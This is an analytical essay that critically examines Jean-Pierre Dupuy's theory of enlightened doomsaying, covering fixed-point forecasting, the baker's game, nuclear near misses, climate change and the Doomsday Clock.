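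In an invented example that is not Dupuy's, a forecaster announces a catastrophe with weight *p*, and people take precautions in proportion to *p*. The resulting chance of catastrophe is max(0, 0.8 − *kp*), where *k* measures how strongly people react. The forecast is consistent with its own effects when *p* = 0.8 − *kp*, which gives *p* = 0.8/(1 + *k*).

| Strength of reaction (*k*) | Self-consistent weight | Resulting chance if the forecaster announces half that weight |
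|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 79 | 0.01 | 0.405 |

The self-consistent weight becomes very small when people react strongly, but it never reaches zero. If the forecaster announces zero, nobody takes precautions and the chance of catastrophe is 0.8. If she announces 0.8, the chance falls to zero in all three cases, and her forecast turns out wrong, as Jonah's did.

Her job is also delicate because, when people react strongly, a small error in the announcement makes a large difference to what happens, as the last column shows. The true forecast is not the safest one. With *k* = 1, an honest forecaster leaves a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, while one who exaggerates can remove the danger altogether. Dupuy might answer that people stop listening to prophets who are regularly wrong. That is a sensible reason to look for a fixed point, but it has nothing to do with the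 nature of time, since a forecaster who believed in a branching future could do the same algebra.

The example shows only the structure of the loop, because Dupuy and Grinbaum deny that their "vanishing, but non-zero weight" is an objective probability or has anything to do with how often the catastrophe would occur. In the chapter, Dupuy calls *e* a probability, but he compares it to the probabilities of quantum mechanics and suggests that the fixed point combines the catastrophe and its absence. He insists that the accident is actual and not merely possible, like a slip of the pen. In his later book *The War That Must Not Occur*, the future of projected time is "fixed but indeterminate". It is hard to see how anyone would measure such a weight, or tell whether a given image of the future had too much of it.

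### Images to pursue and images to block

Dupuy and Grinbaum turned the idea into a practice called ongoing normative assessment, which they recommended to everyone from individual scientists to society as a whole. In its hopeful form, people use research and public debate to arrive at an image of the future that is attractive and credible enough to make them bring that future about. In its fearful form, the image is repellent and credible enough to make them prevent that future.

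Both forms require a balance. People will not believe in a future that is too rosy, and a hopeless one paralyses them. They also will not believe a prediction that comes very early, but a very late one is useless. Forecasters belong to the society whose future they are forecasting, and their forecasts change that future, so they have to keep revising their image of it. They also have to revise the norms by which they judge it, because new facts can change people's norms. This approach takes account of Dupuy's point about changing values, but it does not specify who should revise the norms or how they would know that a revision was an improvement.

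Dupuy and Grinbaum illustrate the method with a remark made in March 2004 by Sir John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police. He said that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through, but that his job was to make sure it did not happen. They interpret him as regarding the catastrophe as both certain and avoidable. But he may simply have meant that some attack will probably succeed over many years, although the police have a good chance of stopping any particular one.

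### The baker's promise

Dupuy's theory of the fixed point also has a mathematical version, whose results are much firmer. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies it to games in which players move in turn. One of these is the assurance game, which *Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) retells as a story about a baker. Peter, the baker, can keep his loaf, in which case he and Mary both get 0, or he can trust Mary and hand it over. Mary then either pays, which gives each of them 1, or leaves without paying, which gives her 2 and Peter −1.

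Game theorists normally solve this by backward induction, starting with the last move. Once Mary has the loaf, she does better by not paying. Peter can work this out, so he keeps the loaf. The result is (0, 0), though both would have preferred (1, 1).

Fourny and colleagues change one assumption. Their players foresee the actual outcome, and would have foreseen any other outcome had it been the actual one. If the outcome were (−1, 2), Peter would foresee it and keep the loaf, because 0 is better than −1. The outcome would then not be (−1, 2), so the players can rule it out. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain. Peter prefers 1 to 0, so he hands over the loaf, and Mary pays. She reasons that if she were going to leave without paying, Peter would have foreseen it, and she would not be holding the loaf.

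Mary thinks that Peter's earlier decision depends on hers counterfactually, meaning that his would have been different if hers had been. She does not think that she can cause his decision. Shores, writing in Ankara, gives an everyday example. If Shores had been in New York at that moment, Shores could not have been in Ankara a second earlier. But being in Ankara now does not cause anyone to have been there a second ago.

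People disagree about whether it is rational to reason like Mary, and the best-known test is Newcomb's problem. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he foresaw that you would take only that box. Some people take both, because the money is already there or it isn't, and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. Others take only the closed box, because they think if they took both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the closed box empty. Fourny and colleagues regard both groups as rational and say they make different assumptions about the past, but their own theory is for people who take only the closed box.

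"Perfect Prediction Equilibrium" proves that every game of a certain type has exactly one outcome that the players would still bring about if they foresaw it. The outcome is also Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Dupuy had conjectured this in 2000. The proof assumes a finite game with no chance moves, in which players see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. The whole solution, including each player's reasoning, must also be common knowledge among the players. Even then, the outcome is not always better for both players than the one backward induction gives. Fourny reports that a similar solution for games with simultaneous moves does not always exist.

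The theorem is an achievement, but it does not prove that doomsaying works. It excludes chance moves, while Dupuy's answer to the doomsayer's problem depends on an accident. The bad outcome also has no weight in the baker's game. The players consider it, find it impossible, and cooperate. If they had to choose between a flood and an expensive dyke, they would rule out the flood in the same way and build the dyke. They could do this because they believe whatever they know. Dupuy designed doomsaying for people who don't believe what they know.

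### Is projected time coherent?

Shores (2022) reconstructs Dupuy's theory sympathetically, then asks how the present can cause the future if the future would be the same whatever happened now. Dupuy's model is Oedipus, who kills his father and marries his mother despite everyone's efforts to prevent it.

The idea of a cause that makes no difference is coherent. If one arsonist sets fire to a barn while another waits nearby in case he loses his nerve, the first causes the fire, even though the barn would have burned without him. Oedipus's fate seems to work like this, since other routes to the same end were always available. But a society in his position has no reason to build a dyke. In the invented forecasting example, the future does vary with the present, since a public that reacts strongly has a much lower chance of catastrophe than one that hardly reacts. The mathematics of fixed points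 therefore gives Dupuy no reason to follow the story of Oedipus, and he would do better to drop the story.

Shores also asks what happens when the predicted date passes without a catastrophe. Dupuy answers that the truth of a statement about what must happen can depend on when somebody makes it. "By next year the flood will necessarily have happened" could be true today and false next year. He draws on an idea from the philosophers Henri Bergson and Jean-Paul Sartre. While people are choosing, several futures are open to them, but once they have chosen, the path they took appears necessary and the others were never possible. Shores thinks this makes the theory consistent, but wonders whether a record of failed predictions, set beside what happened, would look like a branching tree again.

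Shores asks why people who can simply adopt a fixed future should not adopt a good one. The invented example suggests a partial answer, which is that people who hear they are safe may relax, and then they are not safe. But this is not true of every good future. People who expect their neighbours to help build the ark may be more willing to join in, so a forecast that they will finish it could come true. The hopeful form of ongoing normative assessment relies on this possibility. Dupuy needs evidence about how people react to good and bad forecasts, which the theory of time cannot supply.

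Dupuy's general defence is that a metaphysics of time must be consistent and, beyond that, should be "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. Shores reports that he compares this to Henri Poincaré's view that a physicist may choose a non-Euclidean geometry because it is more convenient, not because it is truer. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a physicist can use a geometry without believing in it, while doomsaying is supposed to work by making people believe that the catastrophe is real. Dupuy began with people who do not believe a disaster is coming even when they know that it is. He now asks them to believe in a fixed future because doing so would be useful, which seems much harder.

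## Does enlightened doomsaying help against real threats?

A prophet who prevents a disaster will seem to have been wrong. In Günther Anders's story, Noah mourns his neighbours in advance because nobody will be alive to mourn them after the flood. A carpenter, and then a roofer who says it is already raining over the mountains, want to help make the prophecy false.

Dupuy points out that if the disaster happens, people show such a prophet no gratitude and may accuse him of causing it, and if it doesn't, they laugh at him. On Dupuy's reading of the Bible, which *Diabolical Diagramming* recounts, Jonah foresaw this problem and ran away from God's command because he expected his prophecy to save Nineveh and so turn out false.

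Hans Jonas thought it deeply unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he wrote. This is fair, but any alarmist can say it, including one who was mistaken. To tell who deserves the defence, we have to ask what would have happened without the warning. If a town raises its dyke and the next storm brings water above the dyke's old height, the forecaster deserves some credit. That test relies on the ordinary picture of time, in which the flood could have happened. In projected time, where the future is fixed, a flood that never comes was impossible, so it is hard to say what the warning prevented.

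Noah's helpers are also doing something more ordinary than Dupuy suggests. They are doing the usual work of emergency planners, since an ark keeps people from drowning in a flood but doesn't stop it.

### Ruin as a certainty

In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Dupuy criticised the French "collapsologists", writers who expect industrial civilisation to collapse soon. Some of them had drawn on his work. He agreed that nobody could rule out a collapse but thought they were spreading panic by announcing it badly. One of them, Yves Cochet, had written that the collapse of globalised society was certain by about 2030 and that people could now change its course only marginally.

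The collapsologists quote Jonas with approval, but Dupuy complains that they have missed Jonas's point that a prophet of doom speaks in order to be proved wrong. They influence public opinion but do not use that influence to prevent anything. Cochet has also given up Jonas's defence, because if the 2030s pass without a collapse, he cannot say that his warning helped after saying that no warning could help much.

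Dupuy thinks complacent optimists and people who announce certain ruin both make a disaster more likely, since neither gives anyone a reason to act. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that people certain of war help bring it about, while people certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. Jaspers thought only someone who sees the danger and never forgets it can behave rationally.

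One can follow Jaspers's advice without any new theory of time, by regarding war as possible and terrible. Dupuy instead wants a forecast of a single future that somehow includes both the catastrophe and its absence. He illustrates it with Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report", in which three seers predict crimes. If one disagrees with the other two, the dissent stays in the record alongside their verdict. Dupuy says a prophecy of doom should likewise be an announcement of good news in which the disaster is only faintly visible, like a watermark. Most people who heard such an announcement would probably take it to mean "we should be all right, but we might not be", which is an ordinary statement about chances, though Dupuy insists that the announcement is not one.

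He also complains that the collapsologists credit him with the absurd view that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they believe it is certain. He says he meant "necessary", which is different from "certain". The confusion is partly his own fault, as the subtitle of his 2002 book means "when the impossible is certain". Even the sympathetic *L'Horloge de la fin du monde* (Defilippi, 2021) describes the method as thinking of the catastrophe as certain. *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* (Declerck and Macraigne, 2025) concludes that the quarrel is largely unfounded because each side has misunderstood the other.

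Dupuy still differs from Cochet in practice, since he gives his readers something to do and Cochet gives them very little. It is harder to distinguish Dupuy from an ordinary planner. In an interview published by the Brazilian institute IHU (2020), the philosopher Catherine Larrère calls his method a negative form of foresight, in which people include the catastrophe in their projections so as to avoid it. Planners already do this whenever they write a worst-case scenario. Dupuy goes further by placing the worst case in the only future there is, rather than treating it as one of several possible futures. The question is whether this would change how anyone acts when facing an actual threat.

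### Nuclear near misses

Nuclear war suits the method better than most threats, because it would be sudden and enormous and hardly anyone wants it. Dupuy has written about it often since 2002. In a talk published in the Église catholique's *Actes colloque 2024* (2025), he grants that a nuclear war in Europe is unlikely, but argues that when the stakes are this high, people should treat what is possible as going to happen, so that they have a chance of preventing it.

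Dupuy does not think deterrence is reliable. A government threatens devastating retaliation if an enemy crosses some line, but carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the enemy has reason to doubt it. The former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing admitted that he would never have pressed the button. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said that luck had prevented nuclear war, which had nearly broken out dozens of times.

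Dupuy's main example is from 27 October 1962, when American ships surrounded a Soviet submarine near Cuba. They set off small explosives close to the hull, a signal to surface that they had agreed on with the Soviet command, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, Savitsky. The temperature on board had passed 50 degrees, men were fainting, and Savitsky had lost contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun. He was about to order the launch of nuclear torpedoes, and his political officer agreed. But Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be on board. He objected that Moscow had not authorised the launch, and Savitsky surfaced.

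The Americans did not know that the submarine had nuclear weapons. Dupuy finds it astonishing that the Soviets never told them, since a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. He concludes that governments have rarely practised deterrence.

In the 2020 article he took a more favorable view of the near misses. He suggested that their repetition may have protected people from complacency, and that the lesson of the Cold War was perhaps to stay neither too close to the abyss nor too far from it. He compared the feeling of a near miss to his own when an airliner flying from Rio to Paris disappeared the day after his daughter had taken the same flight. Had she flown a month earlier, he would not have been shaken in the same way.

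This is good psychology but a very dangerous policy. If thirty near misses each carried a 2 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all thirty would be about 55 per cent, and only survivors could later say how useful the fright had been. The submarine is also a poor example of a useful fright, because the Americans did not learn about its torpedoes until forty years later.

Dupuy does recommend a concrete measure, a ban on "tactical" nuclear weapons. Their smaller power tempts commanders to use them on the battlefield, and he believes that any use would escalate until both sides were destroyed. An arms-control expert could recommend the same ban for the same reason without relying on his theory of time.

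Treating the worst as already settled can even make war more likely. Nobody can tell before impact whether a ballistic missile carries a nuclear warhead. Dupuy reports that Russia has therefore decided to treat any missile approaching its territory as a nuclear attack and to launch its own before the missile lands. Pre-emption, which American strategists call "striking second first", follows a similar logic. A government that strikes first because it believes the enemy was about to strike is retaliating against an attack that has not happened.

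Both doctrines alarm Dupuy, and he could reply that these governments are focusing on the wrong future. They treat the enemy's attack as inevitable, when they should fear the war that would destroy them both. He argues that if such a war broke out, the bomb itself would ultimately be to blame, not Putin, Zelensky, Biden or NATO. This correction is helpful, but it means that treating the possible as real is unsafe unless people also know which possibility to choose, and the theory of projected time does not explain how to choose it.

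### The London police

Dupuy and Grinbaum offered Sir John Stevens, London's police commissioner, as a working example of their method. In March 2004, he called an attack on London inevitable while promising to prevent it. VOA News' *London Police Commissioner Warns Terror Attack Inevitable* (2004) reported that he made the familiar request that the public look out for anything suspicious, such as unattended bags on trains. According to The Independent's *UK terror attack 'inevitable' says police chief*, he said there had been 520 arrests since September 2001, that about half had led to charges, and that the police and security services were "working three times harder than ever".

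His successor, Sir Ian Blair, was more careful. In an interview reported in The Daily Star's *al-Qaeda plot against London 'inevitable'* (2005), he said that terrorists would inevitably try to attack the city, but that it was hard to calculate whether they would inevitably succeed. His wording removes the paradox that interested Dupuy and Grinbaum and gives the police just as much reason to work hard.

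In July 2005 suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's trains and a bus. One attack does not show that Stevens had the wrong attitude, since the police had stopped others. But cities also need to plan for when prevention fails, and a city that expects an attack to get through will train its ambulance crews for it. Dupuy and Grinbaum ask people to live with "a damage that will not occur" and treat it as inevitable, and it is unclear whether someone who thinks this way should train the crews.

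### Climate change and those who profit from it

On climate change, Dupuy offers a motive that most planning lacks. Politicians usually appeal to our duties to future generations, but he thinks this fails because we cannot take a personal interest in people who do not exist. He adds that John Rawls, the most influential recent theorist of justice, could not extend his principles across generations, since later generations inherit from earlier ones and can give nothing back.

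Dupuy turns this around with a saying he attributes to Native American tradition, that our children lend us the earth. In his view, our actions get their meaning from the future. If humanity destroyed itself, everything people had ever done would lose its meaning in retrospect, so we should prevent the catastrophe for our own sake. But this argument applies only to the end of humanity, and climate change could flood cities and ruin harvests without coming close to that.

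The method also fits a slow disaster badly. Dupuy wants the catastrophe to have a vanishingly small weight in the future, which makes sense for an event that either happens or does not. Warming is gradual, and some of it has already happened. Shores (2022) noted that even an immediate end to emissions would leave the world at least about 1.5 degrees warmer than before industrialisation. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, suggests that whether catastrophist thinking can lead people to act depends partly on whether they see the catastrophe as in the future or already under way. If it is under way, people need to know how much each measure would reduce the damage, which requires calculation.

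Childs (2025) is more hopeful. In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the English edition of Dupuy's 2002 book, Childs writes that the model could end the paralysis over climate change, in which officials keep pursuing economic growth while counting on inventions that do not yet exist. The review gives no example of anyone the model has moved to act. Childs also wishes Dupuy had distinguished more clearly between natural catastrophes, man-made ones and mixtures of the two.

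Shores doubts that paralysis is the real problem. Dupuy says that people must coordinate around a shared image of the future, but some people make a lot of money from fossil fuels and don't want to join in. Shores retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff about five wealthy men who invited him to talk about the future of technology. One of them was building an underground bunker, and they spent an hour discussing how to control their guards once money had become worthless.

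The story weakens Dupuy's argument more than Shores claims. These men believed in the catastrophe enough to change their plans, as Dupuy wants everyone to do, rather than treating it as a remote possibility, and they planned to save themselves. Belief in a disaster gives people a reason to act, but what they do depends on their interests and on what they think others will do.

Dupuy's best reply is the French system of five-year plans, his model of a society making a prophecy to itself. The planners used study and consultation to find the kind of hopeful image of the future that ongoing normative assessment calls for. Everyone then treated that future as fixed, though they all knew it depended on them. But a plan for growth offers something to most of the people who have to carry it out, while a plan to stop burning oil means a loss for some of them. Those people will probably want compensation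 or have to be compelled, and a shared picture of the future doesn't provide either.

Shores would rather tell people that the future is still open. He draws on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's idea that power is widely distributed and that a small disruption in the right place can spread. He mentions Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement whose handbook explains how to block a road so that the stranded drivers might join in instead of resenting the protesters. This at least gives people who face determined opponents a plan. But many drivers do resent the roadblocks, and, as with Dupuy's method, it is uncertain whether this approach would motivate people better.

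The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas had raised a related worry much earlier. Shores reports that Pelopidas, in *De l'incrédulité à l'action* (2008), observed that Dupuy never translates his ideas into politics. People who see how hard the method would be to put into practice may do nothing and trust that solutions will turn up. Dupuy admits that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action". This is a large concession, because he proposed the method in response to people's failure to act.

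Pelopidas also thought that people might need to have lived through one catastrophe before they could properly fear the next, in which case doomsaying could not prevent the first. Dupuy's near misses help somewhat, because they can frighten people without killing them, but nobody can safely arrange one.

### The Doomsday Clock

Defilippi believes that the Doomsday Clock is a successful example of enlightened doomsaying. In 1945 scientists in Chicago, many of whom had worked on the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Two years later the magazine put a clock on its cover, with midnight standing for the destruction of civilisation. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right to her. The editors moved it to two minutes in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, and to seventeen in 1991, after a treaty to reduce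 strategic weapons. In January 2020 they set it at 100 seconds. By then they counted climate change among the main dangers and had also begun to consider nanotechnology, genetics and artificial intelligence.

Defilippi gives three reasons for the comparison with Dupuy. The Clock is meant to close the gap between knowing about a danger and believing in it. It uses fear to serve reason, or, as the magazine's co-founder Eugene Rabinowitch put it, to "frighten men into rationality". And it invites people to see the present from the point of view of the end.

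The third reason is the weakest. The editors can move the Clock's hands backwards, and one of their slogans was "Turn Back the Clock". They are giving an ordinary warning about how close the world has come to a disaster it may still avoid. Someone who has always thought of the future as branching could easily understand it. If the Clock works, that is evidence that vivid warnings are useful, but it lends little support to a new picture of time.

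The Clock also leaves open what frightened people should do. In 1953, with the hands at two minutes to midnight, Rabinowitch wrote that abolishing nuclear weapons had become much less likely, and that the realistic course was for the West to strengthen its military power. Others who were just as frightened wanted disarmament.

Defilippi's main evidence that the Doomsday Clock has succeeded is that others have copied it. In September 2020 artists turned a large public clock in Manhattan into a countdown of the time left before global warming became irreversible, starting at 7 years and 103 days. It will reach zero around the beginning of 2028, and if life in Manhattan goes on much as before, some people will conclude that the scientists were wrong. The Doomsday Clock cannot fail in this way because it names no date. But people may stop noticing a warning that has been repeated since 1947,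 and nobody can check whether 100 seconds to midnight was the right setting.

Defilippi's greatest fear is a "despotic" form of catastrophism. Governments and companies that helped create a danger could take over the countdown and use it to justify giving up individual freedoms for survival. Dupuy's account of the traditional prophet does little to ease this fear. In the 2020 article, he says that such a prophet pretends to read a future that does not depend on anyone's actions, while secretly choosing a forecast that people's reactions will bring about. This ruse works better if people do not know what he is doing. Dupuy prefers the democratic version, in which everyone knows that the fixed future is a convention. This version is much more respectable, but people may find it hard to be frightened by a convention they have agreed on themselves.

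### Fear, fatalism and a fair test

Defilippi wants researchers to study the Clock's effect on culture and the media. They could not test Dupuy's premise just by comparing alarming messages with calm ones, because an ordinary warning can be as alarming as a prophecy.

A better experiment would give three groups the same facts about a coming flood. The first group would read that the flood will come unless they act. The second would read, in Cochet's manner, that it will come whatever they do. The third would read Dupuy's version, in which the flood is part of the future and they must treat it as inevitable in order to prevent it. The researchers would then measure an action that requires some sacrifice, such as giving money towards a dyke, since people can feel afraid or share an article without doing anything else.

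Dupuy's theory predicts that the third group will give the most. If the second group gave the least, he would be right about the collapsologists, but so would everyone else who has warned against fatalism. Testing his own theory requires comparing the first group with the third. If they gave the same amount, his picture of time would add nothing to a good warning. It would also be worth asking the same people, after several predicted floods had failed to arrive, which forecasters they still believed.
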